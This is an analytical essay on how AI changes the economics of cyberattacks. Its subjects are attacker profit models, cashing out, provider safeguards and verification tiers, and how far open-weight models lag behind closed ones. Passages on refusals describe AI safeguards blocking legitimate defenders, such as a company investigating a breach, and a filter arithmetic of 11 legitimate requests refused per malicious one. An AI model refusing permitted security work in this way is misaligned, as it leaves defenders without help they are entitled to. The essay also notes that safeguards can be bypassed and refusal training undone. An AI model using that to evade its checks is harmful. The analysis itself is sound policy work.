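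The data from early 2026 fits the view that most flaws aren't worth exploiting. Newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. But this data ends in June, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Later figures give more support to the idea that attackers lacked time. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an October analysis by Cisco's security researchers, in which additions to CISA's list had risen by 37% in a year while published flaws had risen by 105%. Microsoft alone published 1,415 advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 by the time of release.

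AI is now finding so many flaws that the share exploited could fall even while attacks increase. A better test would be to take the flaws from 2023 that nobody had exploited by the end of 2025 and count how many of them attackers start using. If lack of time was all that stopped attackers, that number should jump.

### A thousand targets at $2 each

An attack that works on one victim may still lose money overall. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this to explain why most internet users come to no harm despite careless habits. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

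Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. If we also count the cost of trying each target, the expected gain is

*n*(*qv* − *c*) − *F*,

where *n* is the number of targets, *q* the chance of profiting from one, *v* the profit when that happens, *c* the cost per target and *F* the cost of the exploit.

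Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on an exploit and tries it on 1,000 targets at $2 each. One target in 100 pays off, bringing in $500. The attacker takes in $5,000 and spends $3,000, for a gain of $2,000. If only one target in 200 pays off, the attacker takes in $2,500 and loses $500.

These values are invented, though $1,000 is what Epoch's attacks on Firefox cost once everything was ready. Having an agent work on each target separately could cost more than $2 per target. At $3.52 per target, the average cost of an attempt in Fang's 2024 study, the gain would be only $480.

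AI mainly lowers the cost of the exploit (*F*) and the cost per target (*c*). The last column of this table assumes that AI cuts *F* to $100 and *c* to 50 cents. Defenders can reduce the number of targets, the chance of profiting or the profit itself, and they can waste the attacker's effort.

| What defenders do | Gain at the old costs | Gain at the AI costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $4,400 |
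| Patch half the targets, and the attacker can tell which | $500 | $2,150 |
| Add 1,000 decoys that look like real targets | $0 | $3,900 |
| Halve the chance of profiting | −$500 | $1,900 |
| Cut the chance of profiting to a tenth | −$2,500 | −$100 |

To make the attack unprofitable, defenders had to cut the attacker's chance of profiting by 40% at the old costs, but they have to cut it by 88% at the AI costs. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) suggests decoys as a defence, but these become much less useful because the attacker wastes so little on each one.

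Defences that reduce *v* also have to do more than before, but attackers can't get around them with more computing power alone. A clinic with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom, and a bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer leaves the thief with nothing.

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI's mistakes matter little to criminals, since an attacker who fails 10% more often loses only 10% of the value. This slightly understates the loss, because the attacker still has to pay for the failed attempts. If *q* falls from 1% to 0.9%, the gain at the old costs falls by a quarter, from $2,000 to $1,500. At the AI costs, it falls by only 11%, so their argument becomes more accurate as AI gets cheaper.

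Cheap attacks also attract competitors. If ten people attack the same 1,000 targets and share the paying victims equally, each takes in $500. Each spends $600 even at the AI costs, so all ten lose money. These losses might eventually drive some of them away, but the attacks harm victims whether or not the attackers profit.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates the volume of attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each made, the volume would rise sixfold. The study's models generally predict an increase, but we can't tell from the number of attempts alone how many succeed or make money.

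### Getting paid without getting caught

After breaking in, an attacker still has to turn that access into money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A thief can use a mule only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. Herley therefore thinks the difficulty of recruiting mules limits bank theft more than the difficulty of stealing passwords does.

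Selling access avoids this problem but may pay very little. Herley cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or at most 18 cents each. That price is more than a decade old, and access to a company's server is probably worth much more than access to a home computer. But to make the $500 in the example, the attacker would still have to earn more than the first buyer would pay.

Other crimes have had the same bottleneck. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes earlier research on spam, which found that most purchases went through a handful of banks. Spammers could easily replace their websites, but not the banks.

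Ransomware avoids part of this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly, usually in cryptocurrency. Carlini and colleagues also say that many ready-made ransomware tools are available. The novice still has to persuade the victim to pay and turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money without being identified. An AI model could write the messages and explain the steps, but it can't provide a bank account that the police won't trace.

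The best evidence on how much this matters is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which studied discussions on cybercrime forums up to mid-2026. It found that AI had done little to help beginners overcome their lack of skill, partly because ready-made scripts were already available. Technical skill also mattered less to a criminal business than organising the work, dealing with customers and cashing out. Since January 2026, it has been common for people to announce that they have finished a software project with AI and then complain that they can't make money from it.

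This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that the shortage of people who could write exploits was the biggest obstacle for attackers. Both views could be right about different crimes. Much of the activity on these forums is fraud, spam and fake accounts, which need no new exploits. Someone who wants to break into a hospital server may well need one, and would then also have to find a way to get paid.

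Successful novices may not post on forums, but Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible market in tools and guides, as earlier breakthroughs did. That argument is good for 2025 but weaker for the second half of 2026, when a novice with a capable agent might not need to buy anything.

A novice also lacks partners they can trust. Established criminals divide the work between specialists, so one group might break in while another handles the ransom. A newcomer who pays a stranger to launder money can't go to court if the stranger keeps it. Hughes and colleagues saw more scams on the forums in 2026, including fake offers of access to Claude. Agents could reduce the need for partners by doing more of the work, but someone still has to receive the money.

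The risk of arrest also lowers the expected gain by *sL*, where *s* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is how much the attacker would then lose. Suppose the attacker in the example would give up $100,000 to avoid a conviction. A 2% chance of arrest would cancel the $2,000 gain at the old costs, but it would take a 4.4% chance to cancel the gain at the AI costs.

An experienced criminal in a country that doesn't prosecute such attacks may have little to fear, while a teenager living at home in London has much more to lose but may not think about it. Fear of arrest therefore deters careful people more than reckless ones, and more reckless people are gaining access to capable agents.

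### People who don't want money

Profit is a poor predictor of what attackers will do when they want attention, revenge or disruption. Herley notes that getting in is often enough for them, since they may want only a few screenshots or a defaced web page. The hackers who targeted the journalist Mat Honan spent several hours getting into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and wiping several devices. Honan suffered no direct financial loss, and the hackers would have struggled to make money from the attack.

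AI removes more of the obstacles for attackers who aren't after money than for thieves, who also need mules, buyers or a thousand victims. Suppose a teenager would spend $50 to deface a school's website. If each attempt costs $2 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $20 on average. A $1,000 exploit would put the attack beyond the teenager's budget, but a $10 exploit written by an AI agent would not.

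*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides attackers into criminals who maximise profit; states, which may hardly care about cost; and people who only want to disrupt. It recommends planning for the worst attacker instead of the average one. That makes sense for a bank, where one attack could do enormous damage. For most small organisations, the number of people who want to harm them matters more, and it is probably low.

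Fewer attention-seekers may attempt these attacks than the low cost suggests. Someone who only wants to take a website offline can already pay a service to flood it with traffic, which requires no exploit. Letting an AI do the work also may not impress other hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers want company and a reputation for skill, and that forum members often mock people who post AI-written attack tools, though opinion was divided. But a novice who shuts down a school may care more about the news coverage than about what hackers think.

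People who want attention are also easier to catch, because they have to tell somebody. They may therefore make up a larger share of arrested novices than of novice attackers overall.

### Were small organisations too small to rob?

Small organisations may have escaped many attacks because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguished attacks that cost almost the same however many people they hit from attacks that take work for each victim. He argued that attackers who work by hand reach far fewer people, so they have to choose victims worth more than average.

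Suppose a skilled attacker values their time at $100 an hour, and attacking a dental clinic takes ten hours with a 10% chance of getting $5,000. The attack costs $1,000 and brings in $500 on average, so it isn't worth doing even if the clinic has a forgotten server. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the attacker gains $450 on average.

Chauvin adds that even profitable small victims may have been safe, because skilled attackers had limited time and spent it on the most profitable targets. An attacker with 40 hours a week doesn't rob clinics for $200 an hour if large companies bring in $2,000. Agents remove this limit, because one can work on the clinic while another works on the company. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the shortage of skilled people restricted attackers to rich targets or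 generic automated attacks, and that AI agents will end this restriction.

The same reasoning applies to software with few users. If only 200 clinics run the vulnerable appointment system, the attacker in the earlier example loses $400 at the old costs but gains $800 at the AI costs. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers chose popular programs because an exploit for a program with 10 million users never cost a thousand times as much as one for a program with 10,000.

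However, small organisations were never safe from automated attacks. Garrity reports that a third of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plug-ins, which small businesses often use. Part of the increase since 2024 comes from security companies recording more WordPress flaws, but attackers clearly saw some value in these sites. Small organisations mostly avoided attacks in which a person spent hours inside their network, looking for the most valuable files and adjusting the ransom to what they could pay.

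The PaperCut campaign, in which nearly half of the victims' servers were in education, suggests that agents are already making this kind of attention cheaper. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions may multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more. That is a guess. Hughes and colleagues mainly advise "don't panic", and had seen no such change by mid-2026.

Getting paid is still harder with many small victims than with one large one. An attacker who extorts a hundred clinics has to negotiate with each one, and any of them might go to the police. AI agents could handle much of the negotiating, so criminals who already have a safe way to receive ransoms will probably be the first to profit from small victims. A novice might break into the same clinics just as cheaply but not know how to sell the thousands of patient records they stole.

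## Can AI providers keep such attackers out?

AI providers can make attacks with their models slower and riskier for novices, and they probably deter some novices altogether. Providers have little control over open-weight models, which in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Restricting the strongest models therefore gives defenders time, and how much that helps depends on what they fix before a comparable open-weight model comes out.

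### Who gets which model

Besides monitoring customers and cutting them off, a provider can train a model to refuse some requests and add a separate filter that blocks others. It can also check who its customers are, or not release a model to the public. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models had real-time filters that blocked requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

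Some requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, so Anthropic and OpenAI give more help to customers whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access above the public one. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Public models with full safeguards | Public models with full safeguards |
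| Verified individual | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on some models |
| Approved organisation | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red: includes GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Organisation with further approval | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber |

Individual applicants to OpenAI must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work and aims to reply within seven business days. It normally records what approved users do to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access. A novice could lie on the form, but they would be proving their identity to a company that is looking for attackers.

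EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

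OpenAI still released Astra to the public in September, with stronger safeguards, including stricter refusals for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most cyber tasks. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less.

Anthropic's public and restricted models are even closer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. So these companies mostly hold back the versions with fewer safeguards, and the public can already pay for models with much of the same ability.

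That makes the safeguards on public models very important, but they are imperfect. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) reports that preventing bypasses completely is probably impossible, so Anthropic wants them to take enough time and resources that they can be detected before people use them at scale.

A novice also doesn't need a model with a Critical rating to exploit a published flaw in a neglected system. Even if OpenAI kept every attacker away from GPT-6 Cyber, a novice might still be able to break into the third dental clinic with a weaker model.

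### The tester and the thief

Suppose the dental clinic hires someone to test its security. The tester may ask a model for a working exploit for the appointment software to find out whether the server is really at risk. A thief could make the same request, and the provider can't tell from it that only the tester has the clinic's permission.

Strict filters block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests for exploits come from attackers and the rest from defenders. A filter that blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 10% of defenders' would stop 90 requests from attackers and 990 from defenders, or 11 legitimate requests for each malicious one. A real filter might do worse when attackers' and defenders' requests look the same. Checking users' identities helps because it gives the provider information that isn't in the request.

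OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of its safeguards using advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

OpenAI designed the test to show this difference, so it may have chosen requests that its public models usually refuse. The 1.5% doesn't measure how often defenders get help with everyday work. Both companies let anyone use their public models to review code and fix known problems. But individuals can apply only for Blue, and approval for it made almost no difference on this test.

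People who favour strict limits can argue that wrongly helping a thief, who may steal thousands of patient records, does more harm than wrongly refusing a tester, who loses some time. The tester can also apply for verification. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked by Claude and then getting approval a few days after registering.

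But a few days is a long time during a break-in. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. Axios reports that safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that strict refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, calls the restrictions a practical response, because open access would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review their code. But O'Shei points out that vetting favours companies with security budgets and leaves out the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies use. This is less true of Anthropic, which accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access. OpenAI and its competitors also sell these restricted services, so they have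 a commercial reason to favour a system in which defenders apply to them.

Providers can reduce the conflict by giving people the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return, for example, a list of suggested patches. The customer can't ask for an exploit. This would suit the company that makes the dental software, which mainly needs to fix its code, but it wouldn't help the tester much, because the tester needs to show that an attack works.

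Identity checks seem better than refusing everyone, as long as approval is quick and open to small defenders. Organisations can apply before an emergency, but many small ones won't think to, and will first learn about the restrictions when a model refuses to help them.

### Do refusals stop novices or just slow them down?

The evidence that refusals slow novices down is better than the evidence that they stop them. Some participants in RAND's chatbot trial had to make several extra attempts because of refusals. But nearly everyone failed the harder attacks anyway, so the trial can't show how many people would have succeeded if the models had never refused.

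Refusals probably matter more for novices than for experts. An expert can do the refused step by hand and return to the model for the next one, but a single refusal may end a novice's attack because the novice can't do that step alone. Inexperienced users also received 91% of the refusals in the university hacking contest, although the contest was legitimate.

Bans are harder to evaluate. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis show that a provider can catch people who misuse its models, but not how many attackers it missed, how many gave up after a refusal, or how many banned users moved to another model. A ban ends an attack only if the attacker has no good alternative to that company's service.

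Attackers blocked by a provider can use open-weight models instead. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says an attacker can run GLM-5.2 with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". The PaperCut attacker's agents used a DeepSeek model, so an American provider could not have stopped them by closing an account.

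Running an open-weight model privately still takes some effort. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running that model on cloud servers with data-centre chips, which most novices don't own. Many would find it easier to pay a company that hosts the model. That company could monitor them and close their accounts, much as OpenAI can, but a novice can look for the host with the weakest checks.

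The models' own refusals offer less protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. AISI likewise reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Developers could train future models to refuse more, but people who have a model's files can often undo that training easily.

The small number of known attacks by novices doesn't prove that safeguards work, either. Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-generated exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good. Baker thought attackers wanted to use AI on a large scale but weren't yet skilled enough with it. If so, some would-be attackers lacked the skill to succeed even without safeguards. A trial that gave novices the same agent with and without safeguards could separate the effect of safeguards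 from the effect of low skill.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, with up to five attempts per task. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience. AISI then matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates.

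GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On AISI's cyber ranges, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The gap seems to have narrowed, but the newer estimate is based on only two open-weight models. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

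A gap in months also doesn't measure how much less capable the open-weight model is than the best closed one. GLM-5.2 came out only two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but in CAISI's version of ExploitBench it reached 21% of the checkpoints, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. A defender who looked only at the four-month gap could have underestimated how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

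By September, about five months after Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. That lead is within AISI's range of four to seven months. If the next restricted model has a similar lead, keeping it from the public for a year would give defenders about five months before attackers could download a comparable model. Restricting it for the other seven months would do little to keep that ability from attackers.

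Limiting a model to vetted customers might lengthen its lead if competitors catch up partly by training on its answers, since they would find those answers harder to get. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may have been trained partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. But the same ability is often also available in a public version with safeguards, and competitors might learn from that.

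The open-weight models were cheaper too. AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2, on tasks that both models solved every time. A novice who waits a few months may therefore be able to use a similar model for less than half the price, without the original provider's monitoring.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Developers of open-weight models can also delay a release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3 in August. It said it would use the time to test and strengthen the safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws.

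The delay shows that a developer can treat a model's hacking ability as a reason to wait, even when it plans to give the model away. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the files were public. Any safeguards it added in those two weeks would protect only against people who left them in place. AISI also points out that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

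The time was more useful for finding and fixing flaws, though two weeks is very short. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, owners patch half of the remaining unpatched servers every 30 days. Even if every patch had been ready on the first day, 724 servers would still have been unpatched after two weeks. A browser that updates itself every week could have received two rounds of fixes in that time.

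Z.ai argues for releasing the model on the grounds that defenders need open tools too. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Hugging Face's experience supports this. Delaying a release is therefore easier to justify than never releasing the model, since the same files can also help a defender whom every American provider has turned away.

### What can defenders do with five months?

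One view is that restriction only postpones the problem. A novice can wait for a suitable open-weight model, and once it is available nobody can withdraw it. Schneier expected people to pass such models around like hacking tools, and what has happened since fits that prediction.

Others think postponing the problem is very valuable. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is based on the same idea. People on both sides agree that the restriction is temporary but disagree about how much defenders can achieve before it ends.

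A newly found flaw illustrates how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose defenders get a restricted model on day 0, and an open-weight model with the same ability comes out on day *D*. If it takes *R* days to find the flaw and release a patch, owners have *D* − *R* days to install it. If they patch half of the remaining servers every *h* days, the share still unpatched when the open-weight model arrives is

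2^(−(*D* − *R*)/*h*).

Suppose the patch takes 90 days. The table shows how many of 1,000 servers would still be unpatched, counting a month as 30 days.

| Open-weight model arrives after | Owners patch half every 30 days | Owners patch half every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 500 | 945 |
| 5 months | 250 | 892 |
| 7 months | 63 | 796 |

For the faster owners, extending the delay from four months to seven cuts the number of exposed servers by almost 90%. Releasing the patch a day earlier helps exactly as much as holding back the model for another day. To get the most benefit from a restriction, developers should therefore give the model to software makers at the start of the delay and help them turn its findings into patches quickly.

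The faster owners would need about 130 days after the patch came out to patch 95% of their servers, so the whole delay would have to last just over seven months for them to finish in time. The slower owners would need more than four years. A delay of the length AISI measured would help them little, and they run the machines a novice is most likely to be able to break into.

New flaws also keep appearing. If an owner always takes a month to install updates, the server will be missing about a month's worth of patches whenever the open-weight model is released. Delaying one release lets defenders clear a backlog, but the protection lasts only if they also start patching faster or take servers off the internet. Delaying each new generation of models by a few months would give defenders a recurring head start, but they would have to use it every time.

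Some of the help for smaller defenders came late. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Its much larger fund, with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, followed more than four months later, on 21 August. By then, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own within weeks.

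OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise access to Daybreak over six months, which is about as long as the gap that AISI measured. Local governments, community banks and nonprofits are among those eligible. The subsidy pays for access to models, but many of these organisations also need people to install the patches and find servers they have forgotten.
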